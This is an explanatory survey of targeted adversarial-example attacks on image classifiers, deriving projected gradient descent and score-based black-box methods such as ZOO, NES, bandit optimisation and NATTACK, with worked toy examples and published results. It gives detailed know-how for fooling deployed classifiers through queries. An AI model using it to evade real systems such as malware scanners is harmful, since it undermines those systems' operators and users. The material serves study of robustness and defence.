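# Targeted adversarial examples within a norm bound: attacks that use output scores and attacks that see only labels

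## What a targeted attack within a norm bound has to achieve

A targeted adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a machine-learning classifier assigns it a class the attacker chose. The input is usually a photograph. For example, a person sees the same cat before and after the alteration, but the classifier labels the altered photograph a truck. Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in neural networks in 2013. It matters for security because some attackers need one particular mistake. Someone who writes malware, for instance, needs a scanner to label it benign.

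Early studies mostly gave the attacker full access to the network, including its parameters, as Suya, Suri and colleagues observe in *SoK* (2023), a survey of attacks on image classifiers. A deployed model usually sits behind a service, where the attacker can only send inputs and read the outputs. The operator decides whether those outputs include a probability for every class or only a label. Measuring how much that decision matters requires first fixing the task, the measure of distance and the way of counting successes.

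### Logits, probabilities and the predicted label

An image classifier takes a list of numbers and returns a class. For a colour image the numbers are the red, green and blue intensities of each pixel, here on a scale from 0 to 1, so a picture of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. In the notation of Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, the network computes for an input $x$ one number $Z_i(x)$ per class $i$, the *logit* of that class. The softmax function then turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one:

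$$F_i(x) = \frac{e^{Z_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{Z_j(x)}}.$$

People usually read $F_i(x)$ as the probability that $x$ belongs to class $i$, though the model is not guaranteed to be right that often. The *predicted label* $C(x)$ is the class with the highest probability, which is also the class with the highest logit. For example, if the classes are cat, fox, truck and ship, and a picture of a cat produces the logits 3, 2, 1 and 0, then the probabilities are 64.4, 23.7, 8.7 and 3.2 per cent, and the label is cat. A *score* is any such number, whether a logit, a probability or a service's own confidence value.

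What decides a targeted attack is the *margin* of the target class $t$, its logit minus the highest logit among the other classes:

$$m_t(x) = Z_t(x) - \max_{i \neq t} Z_i(x).$$

The attack succeeds when the margin becomes positive. In the example, the margin of truck is 1 − 3 = −2. An attacker who sees the probabilities but not the logits can still compute this margin, because dividing one softmax probability by another cancels their common denominator. Up to rounding, log(0.087/0.644) is also −2. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of 59 attacks that do not use the network's parameters, subtracts in the opposite order, so its attacks push the difference down to zero.

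### One chosen class

The attacker starts with an input $x$, a target class $t$ other than the present label, and a norm bound $\varepsilon$ (epsilon), and has to find an input $x'$ such that

$$C(x') = t, \qquad \|x' - x\|_p \le \varepsilon, \qquad x' \in [0,1]^n.$$

The last condition keeps $x'$ a valid image, and $p$ specifies the norm. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) sets essentially this task and counts an attack as successful only if the classifier outputs the target class. If the target is truck and the classifier labels the altered cat image a fox, the attack has failed.

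Carlini and Wagner instead pose the problem of finding the *smallest* change that produces $t$. The two forms can be converted into each other, since a search for the smallest change succeeds at bound $\varepsilon$ whenever the change it finds is no longer than $\varepsilon$. But the choice of form affects how attacks search. In the scheme of Zheng and colleagues, attacks that see scores look for a positive margin inside a fixed ball, while attacks that see only labels start from an input that already has the desired label and shrink its distance to the original.

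An *untargeted* attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label. With two classes, this is the same task as a targeted attack. With a thousand, the untargeted attacker can aim for whichever of the 999 wrong classes is nearest. No chosen target can be closer than that, and most will be farther away. The nearest wrong class may well be similar in meaning, such as another breed of dog, and that mistake is of little use to most attackers.

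Carlini and Wagner measured the gap between untargeted and targeted attacks on Inception v3, a classifier for the thousand ImageNet classes, with full access to the network. Their attack never failed, and the change it needed had an average Euclidean length of 0.32 for an untargeted attack, 0.96 for a randomly chosen target, and 2.22 for the class that the network ranked least likely. A random target therefore required a change three times as long as an untargeted attack did, and the least likely class about seven times as long. The ratio in queries may be quite different, but these distances show that an attack's results depend on how the targets are chosen. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, chose the least likely class to get mistakes such as mistaking a dog for an airplane.

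### Measuring and limiting the change

Write $\delta = x' - x$ for the change. Two norms dominate the literature:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

The L-infinity norm of a perturbation is the largest change to any single value. The inputs within $\varepsilon$ of $x$ under this norm form a box centred on $x$, so an attacker can move every pixel value up or down by as much as $\varepsilon$ at the same time. The L2 norm is the perturbation's Euclidean length. Under this norm the inputs within $\varepsilon$ form a ball, so a large change to one value leaves less room for changes to the others.

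A bound in one norm is a poor guide to a bound in the other. A corner of the L-infinity box lies a Euclidean distance of $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$ from the centre, so changing each of 150,528 values by 0.01 gives an L2 length of about 3.9. Conversely, an L2 length of 0.96 spread evenly over the 268,203 values of an Inception image changes each value by less than 0.002, which is under half the distance between neighbouring intensities in an 8-bit picture. Image files can only store whole steps, so the changed values have to be rounded. Carlini and Wagner found that rounding slightly weakened their adversarial examples, and where necessary they compensated by changing one pixel value at a time.

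Neither norm measures what people notice. A photograph shifted sideways by one pixel looks the same, though the change may be very large in both norms. Carlini and Wagner decline to say which distance is best and leave the search for a better one to others. Researchers still use norm bounds because they are easy to state and check.

The bound is also easy to enforce. *Projection* takes a point outside the ball to the nearest point inside it. For the L-infinity box, this means clipping each $\delta_i$ to the range $[-\varepsilon, \varepsilon]$. For the L2 ball, it means multiplying the whole change $\delta$ by $\varepsilon/\|\delta\|_2$ whenever its length exceeds $\varepsilon$. With a bound of 0.1, the change (0.2, −0.05) becomes (0.1, −0.05) under the L-infinity norm and about (0.097, −0.024) under L2. A further clip, which *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes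 for pixel intensities, brings every value back into the valid range. This never lengthens the change, because the original image is already in that range.

### The attack with full access

Someone who holds the network can compute how fast each logit responds to each input value. The list of these slopes is the *gradient*, and the standard way to exploit it is *projected gradient descent*, the natural reference point for any attack that has to manage with less. The attacker chooses a loss that falls as the target class gains ground, commonly the cross-entropy $L(x,t) = -\log F_t(x)$, and repeats the step

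$$x_{k+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\big(x_k - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_k, t))\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is a small step size and $\Pi_\varepsilon$ the projection. In each round the attacker computes the gradient of the loss, keeps only the sign of each entry, moves every input value by $\alpha$ in the direction that lowers the loss, and projects the result back into the ball. The loop ends when the predicted label is $t$ or patience runs out.

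For the L-infinity norm, using only the sign of each slope and ignoring its size is optimal to a first approximation. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the argument. If an output changes at a constant rate $g_i$ per unit of change in value $i$, the total change is $\sum_i g_i \delta_i$. When each $\delta_i$ can range over $[-\varepsilon, \varepsilon]$ independently, each term is largest at the end of the range that matches the sign of $g_i$, whatever the size of the slope. The best change is therefore $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$, and the gain is $\varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|$. Under an L2 bound, a larger change to one value leaves less room to change the others, so values with steeper slopes should change more. The best change then points along $g$ itself, and the gain is $\varepsilon\|g\|_2$. The L2 version of the attack therefore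 replaces the sign with the gradient divided by its length.

The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single step of size $\varepsilon$, which is rarely enough to reach a chosen class. When Carlini and Wagner tried it on Inception v3 with random targets, it reached the target on 2 per cent of the images, even though they searched for an $\varepsilon$ that would work. Many small signed steps reached it on 99 per cent. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio give the targeted form of the repeated step, with the minus sign. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) gives the untargeted form, which increases the loss of the correct class, and adds random starting points inside the ball.

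A search that follows gradients can get stuck at a point that is better than its surroundings but not the best overall, so a failed attack might reflect bad luck. Mądry and colleagues also used random starts to test for this. They ran the attack from 100,000 random starts on each of five images from two small collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs in ten classes). The runs ended at many points that were far apart but had nearly the same loss. The researchers conjecture that no attack relying on gradients alone will do much better, but they admit that a few isolated and much better points could exist. This makes projected gradient descent a reasonable benchmark, though the tests were untargeted and the networks were small compared with those used for ImageNet.

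Attackers without the gradient also have to choose a loss. Carlini and Wagner compared seven losses and found that cross-entropy, the most popular in the earlier literature, did worst, while a loss based on the logit margin did best, with changes to the input up to three times smaller. They attributed the difference to the constant their method uses to weigh loss against distance, because no single value of it works throughout the search with cross-entropy. Their ranking may not fully carry over to projected gradient descent, which has no such constant because the projection enforces the distance limit.

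### An example with two input values

Everything so far fits into a toy model with two input values. Let $a$ and $b$ be the changes to them, and let the margin of the target class after the change be

$$m(a,b) = -0.7 + 3a - 4b.$$

Without any change, the target is behind by 0.7. The gradient of the margin is (3, −4) everywhere, so raising the first value helps and lowering the second by the same amount helps a little more.

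Under an L-infinity bound, the best attack moves both values to the limit, $a = \varepsilon$ and $b = -\varepsilon$, which adds $7\varepsilon$. The margin reaches zero at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, with the change (0.1, −0.1), so the direction is (1, −1). Under an L2 bound, the best attack follows the gradient, whose length is 5, and adds $5\varepsilon$. The margin then reaches zero at $\varepsilon = 0.14$, with the change (0.084, −0.112). At exactly these distances the two leading classes tie, and a slightly larger change in the same direction changes the label. Each solution is slightly larger than necessary under the other norm. The L2 solution moves the second value by more than 0.1, and the L-infinity solution has a Euclidean length of 0.141. A poor direction increases the required change much more than this, since an attacker who changed only the first value would have to move it by 0.233.

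With a step size of 0.04 and an L-infinity bound of 0.12, the change after one step is (0.04, −0.04) and the margin is −0.42. The margin is −0.14 after two steps and +0.14 after three, so the label flips. With a bound of 0.09, the third step would exceed the bound, the projection would pull the change back to (0.09, −0.09), and the margin would stay at −0.07 however many more steps the attack took. In this toy model, that failure proves that no solution exists within the bound, but for a real network it would only be evidence of that.

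### Why many input values help the attacker

In the toy example, each of the two values had to move by a tenth of its range, which would be a very visible change. Real images have many more values, so an attacker can change each one much less. Suppose an image has 150,528 values and the margin responds to each with a slope of only 0.001, up or down. Moving one value by 0.01 in the direction that helps the attacker shifts the margin by 0.00001, but moving all of them shifts it by 150,528 × 0.001 × 0.01, or about 1.5. This is about twice the gap of 0.7 in the toy example. Closing that gap would require moving each value by only 0.0047, little more than one intensity step in an 8-bit image. Goodfellow and colleagues give the general form, in which moving each of $n$ inputs by $\varepsilon$ shifts the output by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of the slopes. The shift grows with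 $n$, while the L-infinity norm of the change stays at $\varepsilon$.

If the attacker picked the 150,528 signs by coin toss, most of the tiny shifts would cancel, and the margin would typically move by about 0.004 instead of 1.5, a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, or 388. Random noise of the same strength therefore leaves most images with their old label. To change the label, the attacker needs to know which signs help, and without the gradient, which gives them directly, has to find them by querying the model.

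Constant slopes are a simplification, and the theory behind the sum is in dispute. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. As evidence, they cited the success of their one-step method, which raised one network's error rate on MNIST to 89.4 per cent with $\varepsilon$ = 0.25. Many networks are made of linear pieces, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the premise by counting the pieces along a line from the original image. The original and its adversarial version lay on different pieces, and the line crossed more pieces in the adversarial direction than in a random one, so the premise is not literally true. Carlini and Wagner, however, found that the logit of the target class rises along a nearly straight line on the way from an image to its adversarial version, with a correlation above 0.9 on MNIST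 and CIFAR-10. The findings are compatible, since a path can have many small kinks and still climb steadily. The arithmetic above depends on the steady climb, but the kinks are a reason to recompute the slopes after every step.

### What the attacker gets to see

Attackers differ in how much a model returns to them. The table takes the cat picture from before, with truck as the target class.

| Feedback | What the attacker learns from the picture |
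|---|---|
| Gradients | all slopes of all logits, and the scores as well |
| All scores | cat 64.4%, fox 23.7%, truck 8.7%, ship 3.2% |
| Top-k scores (k = 2) | cat 64.4%, fox 23.7% |
| Ordered labels (k = 2) | cat, fox |
| One label | cat |

Each row includes everything in the rows below it, so an attack that needs only one label also works against a model that returns scores. An attack that needs scores can't run against a model that returns only a label.

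In the toy example, an attacker with the gradient can read off the slopes 3 and −4 directly. An attacker who sees all the scores can try the change (0.04, −0.04), see the margin rise from −0.70 to −0.42, and learn that the direction is good. A handful of such comparisons gives an estimate of the gradient. An attacker who sees only one label gets the same label for this query as for the unaltered input, and the same is true of every other change too small to cross the *decision boundary*, the set of inputs at which the predicted label changes. Top-k feedback gives an intermediate amount of information. In the table, truck is already missing at k = 2. The remaining 11.9 per cent may be split between truck and ship in almost any proportion, and a change that raised truck's share by a third at ship's expense would not alter the output. Once the target class is among the top k, its score is as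 informative as it is when all the scores are visible. At every level of access, it also helps to have a *surrogate model*, a similar network whose gradients the attacker can compute.

The names for these levels vary. Score-based attacks use the scores that the model returns. Ilyas and colleagues call an attack label-only even when it sees an ordered list of labels, but the term more commonly means that the attack sees only a single predicted label. Suya and colleagues call this narrower case hard-label, and Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, call it decision-based. Researchers also differ on which level an attacker will meet in practice. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge hold that real applications rarely expose scores, while Suya and colleagues say that most prediction services return scores for the few most likely classes. Both can be right, since a photo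 app that sorts its user's pictures has no reason to display a confidence value, but a service for software developers often has one.

### Counting queries and successes

A *query* is one input submitted to the model, and the *query budget* is the number of queries an attacker may make in one attack. Budgets exist because services charge money and limit the rate of requests, and because thousands of nearly identical pictures may arouse suspicion. The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts that reach the target class within both the norm bound and the query budget. Interpreting it requires knowing both limits and how the targets were chosen. Ilyas and colleagues, for instance, drew images and target classes at random, set the L-infinity bound at 0.05, and let each attack run until it succeeded or reached a very high query cap, which was one million when the attacker saw all the scores.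 Such a test measures how often an attack eventually succeeds, not how often it would succeed within ten thousand queries.

Untargeted attacks on ordinary networks succeed so often that success rates barely differ between methods. Suya and colleagues therefore want methods compared in harder settings, including targeted attacks. They also want comparisons to report computing time on the attacker's own machine, which query counts don't include.

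Most studies report the average or median number of queries next to the success rate, but the average usually covers only successful attempts. Suppose attack A succeeds on 50 images out of 100, using 1,000 queries each, and gives up on the rest. Attack B does the same on those 50 and then succeeds on another 40, using 20,000 queries each. B is at least as good on every image, yet its average is about 9,400 queries against 1,000 for A. Averages of distance have the same problem. On the hardest targets in MNIST, Carlini and Wagner found that one of their weaker losses needed a mean change of 2.93, against 6.03 for the best one. But the weaker loss had succeeded on 18 per cent of the images, presumably the easy ones, and the best on all of them. Two averages are comparable only if the attacks succeeded on the same images. It is safer to report the success rate at a stated query budget, or better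 still a curve of success against queries used, in which a failed attempt counts as a failure at every budget up to the cap.

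## Estimating the gradient from output scores

An attacker who sees all the scores can measure a slope by comparing the target class's margin at two nearby inputs. With enough slopes, the attacker can estimate the gradient and run projected gradient descent almost unchanged. Measuring slopes takes queries, so methods differ mainly in how many slopes they need.

### One input value at a time

Let $f(x)$ be the quantity the attacker wants to raise, such as the margin of the target class. To learn how $f$ responds to input value $i$, the attacker raises that value by a small amount $h$, queries the model, lowers it by $h$, queries again, and divides the difference in $f$ by the distance between the two inputs:

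$$\hat g_i = \frac{f(x + h e_i) - f(x - h e_i)}{2h},$$

where $e_i$ stands for a change of one in value $i$ and none elsewhere. This is a *finite difference*. In the toy model with two input values, the margin was $-0.7 + 3a - 4b$. Moving $a$ by 0.01 each way gives margins of −0.67 and −0.73, and 0.06/0.02 = 3. The same test on $b$ gives −4. An attacker could save queries by comparing each raised input with the unchanged one, but the error of that shortcut shrinks only in proportion to $h$. The error of the two-sided version shrinks with $h^2$, because constant curvature adds the same amount on both sides and cancels.

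*ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) calculates how long it takes to estimate the gradient for Inception v3. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values, so one full gradient takes 536,406 queries, two for each value. At 20 milliseconds per query, a single step takes about three hours, and a targeted attack may need hundreds of steps.

Their attack, named after zeroth-order optimisation (optimisation that uses only function values), therefore never computes a full gradient. In each iteration it picks 128 input values at random, estimates the slope for each with two queries, and updates them all at once. The loss, which follows Carlini and Wagner, is the squared L2 length of the change plus a constant times the amount by which the target class's log-probability falls below that of the most probable class. The attack thus looks for a small change but has no fixed norm bound.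 To speed up the attack on ImageNet, the researchers start the search on a coarse grid of 32 by 32 colour pixels, which is enlarged to full size before each query. The search later moves to finer grids, where it samples most often from the regions that have changed most.

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded on every image in the untargeted tests. The targeted tests used 100 images from each collection, with all nine other classes as targets, and the attack succeeded in 98.9 per cent of cases on MNIST and 96.8 per cent on CIFAR-10. The average length of its changes was about the same as for Carlini and Wagner's attack with full access. Finite differences thus lose little in quality, but they require many queries. One run on MNIST could take 3,000 iterations, or 768,000 queries, and the attack could repeat the run for up to nine values of the constant.

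There is less evidence from ImageNet. An untargeted attack on 150 images succeeded on 88.9 per cent of them within 1,500 iterations. The targeted test used only one image, a bagel on which the untargeted attack had failed. The target class was "grand piano", to which the network gave a probability of 0.0006 per cent. The attack first succeeded at iteration 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries. Without the gradual move to finer grids, it did not succeed in 20,000 iterations. This shows that such an attack is possible on a large network, but one image is not enough to estimate how often it works.

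### Moving every value at once

A finite difference works along any direction, not only along one input value. Ilyas and colleagues exploited this with *natural evolution strategies* (NES), a general method for optimising a function without derivatives. It replaces $f(x)$ by its average over a cloud of random points around $x$:

$$J(x) = \mathbb{E}\,[f(x + \sigma u)], \qquad u \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

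Each entry of the *probe* $u$ is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and $\sigma$ is the *sampling width*. The gradient of this average doesn't require the gradient of $f$. Write $\pi(z|x)$ for the density of the cloud at a point $z$. Moving $x$ shifts the density but leaves each $f(z)$ as it was, so

$$\nabla J(x) = \int f(z)\,\nabla_x \pi(z|x)\,dz = \int \pi(z|x)\,f(z)\,\nabla_x \log \pi(z|x)\,dz.$$

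The second step uses the identity $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$, which turns the integral back into an average over the cloud. For a Gaussian cloud, $\log \pi(z|x)$ is $-\|z-x\|_2^2/2\sigma^2$ plus a constant, and its gradient with respect to $x$ is $(z-x)/\sigma^2 = u/\sigma$. Hence

$$\nabla J(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\,[f(x + \sigma u)\,u].$$

The attacker could draw some probes, query the model at each point and average, but the result would be very noisy. In the toy model with $\sigma = 0.001$, the starting margin of −0.7 alone contributes −700$u$ to every sample, while the slopes contribute only a few times $u$. The large term averages to zero eventually. Ilyas and colleagues remove it at once by using each probe together with its opposite, $-u$. With $q$ such pairs, the estimate is

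$$\hat g = \frac{1}{q} \sum_{i=1}^{q} \frac{f(x + \sigma u_i) - f(x - \sigma u_i)}{2\sigma}\, u_i.$$

Every term is a slope along a probe, multiplied by the probe. The attacker then takes the usual signed step and projects the result back into the ball:

$$x_{k+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\big(x_k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\hat g)\big).$$

Ilyas and colleagues used a sampling width of 0.001, a step size of 0.01 and 50 samples per estimate. Each step therefore takes 50 queries if the samples are single points, as in their formula, or 100 if they are pairs, as in their pseudocode.

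In *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples*, an earlier version of the same work, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) tested the targeted attack on 1,000 images each from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. As in the later version, they chose targets at random, with the same norm bound and query cap. The attack succeeded on 99.6 per cent of the CIFAR-10 images with a mean of 4,910 queries, and on 99.2 per cent of the ImageNet images with a mean of 24,780. They reported that it needed two to three orders of magnitude fewer queries than earlier gradient-estimation attacks. The 3.9 million queries that Chen and colleagues used for the bagel are consistent with that figure, but the comparison is rough because Chen and colleagues minimised L2 length and chose a hard image.

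### Two probes in the toy model

Take the probes (1, 1) and (1, −1) and a width of 0.01. The first pair of queries changes the two values by (0.01, 0.01) and (−0.01, −0.01), which gives margins of −0.71 and −0.69 and a slope of −1. The second pair gives −0.63 and −0.77, a slope of 7. Multiplying each probe by its slope and averaging gives

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[-1\cdot(1,1) + 7\cdot(1,-1)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}(6,-8) = (3,-4),$$

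which is the exact gradient, from four queries. A signed step of 0.04 then makes the change (0.04, −0.04), the same first step as with full access.

These two probes recover the gradient exactly because they are perpendicular, equally long and as numerous as the input values. Random probes recover it only on average. Suppose the attacker chooses each sign in both probes by coin toss. Half the time the probes lie along different diagonals, and the estimate is (3, −4). A quarter of the time both lie along the first diagonal, and the estimate is (−1, −1). In the remaining quarter both lie along the second, and the estimate is (7, −7). The average is (3, −4), but an attacker who draws (−1, −1) moves the first value the wrong way. Lowering both values by 0.04 still raises the margin, but only by 0.04, compared with 0.28 for the right step.

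With two input values, random probes need as many queries as changing one value at a time, and they estimate the gradient less accurately. Random probes work better when there are far too many values to test individually, because the attacker can stop after a few dozen probes and still have changed every value.

### How the error grows

For a function with constant slopes, the expected squared error of the NES estimate has a simple form. If there are $n$ input values and $q$ pairs of Gaussian probes,

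$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat g - g\|_2^2 = \frac{n+1}{q}\,\|g\|_2^2.$$

The error arises because the slope along a probe mixes the effects of all $n$ values. Multiplying the slope by the probe therefore adds a share of every other value's effect to each value's estimate. These added shares have random signs, so they average out over many queries, but halving the error takes four times as many queries.

With 25 pairs and 268,203 values, the error is about 100 times as long as the gradient. The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is about 0.01, so the two are almost perpendicular. If all slopes have the same size, 50.4 per cent of the estimated signs are right, and a step that uses them gains less than one per cent of what a step with the true signs would gain.

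The attack works anyway because the errors in its gradient estimates differ from step to step, while the useful part stays roughly the same. A mean of 24,780 queries is about 500 steps of 25 pairs. If the gradient stayed the same throughout, those pairs together would get about 59 per cent of its signs right. An experiment in *Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018) suggests that this level of accuracy can be effective. They gave a randomly chosen 20 per cent of the signs their true values and set the rest at random, so about 60 per cent were right. A single step of 0.05 then changed the label on more than 60 per cent of ImageNet images. That test was untargeted, and reaching a chosen class is presumably harder.

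With a fixed number of queries, more probes per step make each gradient estimate more accurate but leave fewer steps. The errors of many less accurate steps partly cancel, so the number of probes per step matters less than it might seem. More probes per step help most when the gradient changes direction quickly, because earlier estimates soon become useless.

The sampling width involves a different trade-off. NES estimates the slope of the blurred function $J$, so a wide cloud can hide the local slope. *On Adaptivity in Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2026) gives a bound that separates this effect from the effect of dimension. For one pair of probes drawn from a sphere and rescaled accordingly,

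$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat g\|_2^2 \le 2n\,\|\nabla f(x)\|_2^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2 n^2 L^2,$$

where $L$ limits how fast the gradient can change from place to place. The second term vanishes as the width shrinks. The first doesn't depend on the width at all, so no choice of $\sigma$ removes the cost of having many inputs. On paper the smallest width is best, but a small width also produces small differences in the score, which rounding and noise can swamp.

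Changing the kind of random probe reduces the variance of the estimate only to a limited extent. *Revisiting Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2025) looks for the probe distributions with the least variance, and *Position* (2026) notes that the variance is still proportional to the dimension under the usual choices. *Position* recommends structured probes, such as ones that change only some of the values, and warns that a reduction in variance has to be weighed against the queries needed to achieve it. Images have a good deal of structure that such probes can use.

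### Carrying the estimate forward

Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry first asked whether NES wastes information. Each slope along a probe gives one linear equation for the $n$ unknown entries of the gradient. With 100 equations and 268,203 unknowns there are infinitely many solutions, and least squares gives the shortest. The researchers proved that NES comes close to this solution when there are few probes compared with unknowns, and that least squares is the best estimate without prior knowledge of the gradient.

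Their numerical bound is weak. For 100 queries and 300,000 values, it allows the two estimates' inner products with the gradient to differ by up to $1.25\,\|g\|_2^2$, but the least-squares inner product can never exceed $\|g\|_2^2$. Their conclusion is still plausible, because random probes in so many dimensions are almost perpendicular to one another, and both methods give the same direction when the probes are exactly perpendicular and of equal length.

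An attacker knows something about the gradient before estimating it. Along the path of an NES attack, the gradients at successive steps had a cosine similarity of about 0.9, so the last gradient is a good guess at the next. Neighbouring pixels also tend to have similar gradient values. Averaging a gradient over square tiles gave a result that still pointed roughly the same way as the original.

Their method uses *bandit optimisation*, the theory of repeated choices in which the chooser learns only the result of the option taken. The attacker keeps a running guess $v$ of the gradient's direction. Each round, they draw a random vector $w$ and query two images, one moved slightly along $v + \delta w$ and the other along $v - \delta w$, for a small $\delta$. If the first gives the higher loss, $v$ shifts towards $w$, and otherwise away from it, by an amount proportional to the difference. The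 attacker then moves the image a step along $v$ and starts the next round from the same $v$, whereas NES starts each estimate from scratch. Because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, $v$ has only one entry per colour for each tile of 6 by 6 pixels, which reduces the number of unknowns by a factor of 36.

The experiments used 10,000 ImageNet images, Inception v3 and a limit of 10,000 queries. All the attacks were untargeted, although the researchers say the method adapts easily to target a chosen class.

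| Norm | Attack | Failure rate | Mean queries, own successes | Mean queries, images NES solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | NES | 22.2% | 1,735 | 1,735 |
| L-infinity | Bandit, past steps only | 11.6% | 1,781 | 1,214 |
| L-infinity | Bandit, past steps and tiles | 4.6% | 1,117 | 703 |
| L2 | NES | 34.4% | 2,938 | 2,938 |
| L2 | Bandit, past steps only | 30.4% | 2,690 | 2,421 |
| L2 | Bandit, past steps and tiles | 15.5% | 1,858 | 999 |

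On the images that NES solved under the L-infinity bound, the version that remembers past steps needs 30 per cent fewer queries than NES. Its overall average is slightly higher, 1,781 queries against 1,735, but that average includes harder images on which NES failed. The full method cuts the queries on the images that NES solved by a factor of 2.5 under the L-infinity bound and 2.9 under L2. On VGG16, an older network, the full method failed more often than NES under the L2 bound, on 17.2 per cent of the images against 11.6 per cent. The researchers had tuned both attacks on Inception v3 only.

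### When the scores stop responding

All these methods need a small change in the input to produce a measurable change in the output. The softmax function can prevent this. If truck's logit is 20 below cat's, truck's probability is at most about two in a billion. The slope of a probability equals the probability times the slope of its logarithm, so a probe that changes the log-probability by a thousandth changes the probability by only about two in a trillion. Chen and colleagues found that trained networks often put nearly all the probability on one class, and they call the logarithm in their loss essential for that reason. Tiny slopes alone do not harm a signed step, because it ignores the overall scale of the estimate. The estimate suffers when the returned scores lose the digits that distinguish two queries, and taking the logarithm cannot recover a target probability that was returned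 as zero.

Numerical precision also limits these estimates. In the earlier example, the image had 150,528 values whose slopes were all 0.001 in size. Changing one value by 0.0001 each way, as Chen and colleagues do, shifts the margin by 0.0000002, which is close to the smallest difference that single-precision numbers near 1 can represent. A pair of NES probes with a width of 0.001 changes all the values and typically shifts the margin by about 0.0008, so random directions are much less sensitive to rounding. But if the probability of truck is 8.7 per cent, that shift changes it by less than 0.0001, and a service that returns three decimals will usually return the same score for both probes. An operator can hinder the attack by rounding scores on purpose or, as in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026), by disturbing the gradient estimate.

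Rounding the input can cause just as much trouble. Neighbouring intensities in an 8-bit image are 0.0039 apart, so a value must move by half of that to round to a different one. With a width of 0.001, an NES probe moves only about 5 per cent of an 8-bit original's values that far. An attacker who has to upload ordinary image files therefore needs wider probes, which average the slope over a larger region.

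Some models have no useful local slope. Thermometer encoding, a defence, replaces each input value with a record of which thresholds it exceeds, so the output is flat between thresholds and jumps at each one. *NATTACK* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2019) compared several attacks on a CIFAR-10 network with this defence, using an L-infinity bound of 0.031. The attack of Chen and colleagues, which changes each value by only 0.0001, never worked on this network, although it succeeded 99.3 per cent of the time on an undefended one. The NES attack succeeded 96.5 per cent of the time on the defended network. It changes thousands of values at once, so a few presumably cross a threshold in every query.

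### Learning a distribution of adversarial examples

NES did worse on other defended networks. It succeeded on 42.3 per cent of the images when the defence combined thermometer encoding with training on adversarial examples. Li and colleagues suspected that NES did worse because the gradients of non-smooth networks are unreliable, so they changed what the attack optimises. Their attack, NATTACK, looks for a probability distribution over the whole ball that is likely to produce an adversarial image when sampled.

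The distribution starts as a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and a fixed width, over a grid of 32 by 32 colour pixels. In each iteration the attacker draws a batch of points, 300 by default, and turns each into an image by enlarging the grid if necessary, squashing the values into the valid range with a smooth function, and projecting the result into the ball around the original. The attacker queries the model with these images, computes their losses, and standardises them by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. The NES formula then shifts $\mu$ towards the points with low losses. At the end, the attacker draws images from the distribution until one is adversarial.

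The NES attack estimates a slope around the current image before projecting, so some of its queries may fall outside the ball, at images the attacker is not allowed to use. NATTACK projects before it queries, so every query tests a valid candidate. It also needs only the change in the average loss as $\mu$ moves, not the slope of the network at a particular point, and the average loss is smooth even if the network is not.

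Li and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on 13 defended and two undefended networks. NATTACK succeeded on every image against six of the defences and on more than 90 per cent of images against another five. Adversarial training was the most effective defence, with NATTACK succeeding on 47.9 per cent of images and NES on 40.3 per cent. Both attacks succeeded every time on undefended Inception v3, so the evidence for NATTACK's higher success rate comes mainly from defended models.

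Li and colleagues also added their method's components to the NES attack one at a time. On the network where NES had reached 42.3 per cent, projecting before the query raised the success rate to 54.7 per cent, adding the smooth squashing function raised it to 83.3, and standardising the losses raised it to 90.9, close to the full method's 91.2. The squashing function made the largest difference, and on CIFAR-10 it doesn't reduce the number of unknowns. Their explanation may be right, but the test doesn't separate the effect of the network's smoothness from the other effects of the new variables.

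Li and colleagues also trained a second network to predict a good starting $\mu$ from the original image, using pairs of images and adversarial examples that the attack had already produced. With a smaller batch of 40, this raised the success rate from 82 to 91.9 per cent and cut the average time per success from 71 to 48 seconds on an ImageNet classifier that randomly resizes and pads each input.

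### Recent uses of the same estimate

Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly kept the paired random probe and changed other parts of the method. *Zeroth-Order Optimization is Secretly Single-Step Policy Optimization* (2025) introduces ZoAR, an estimator with lower variance. With one update rule, plain zeroth-order optimisation needed 5.92 times as many iterations as ZoAR to reach a successful attack. The test used untargeted attacks on MNIST, whose images have only 784 values, so it is weak evidence of how much the estimator would save on ImageNet.

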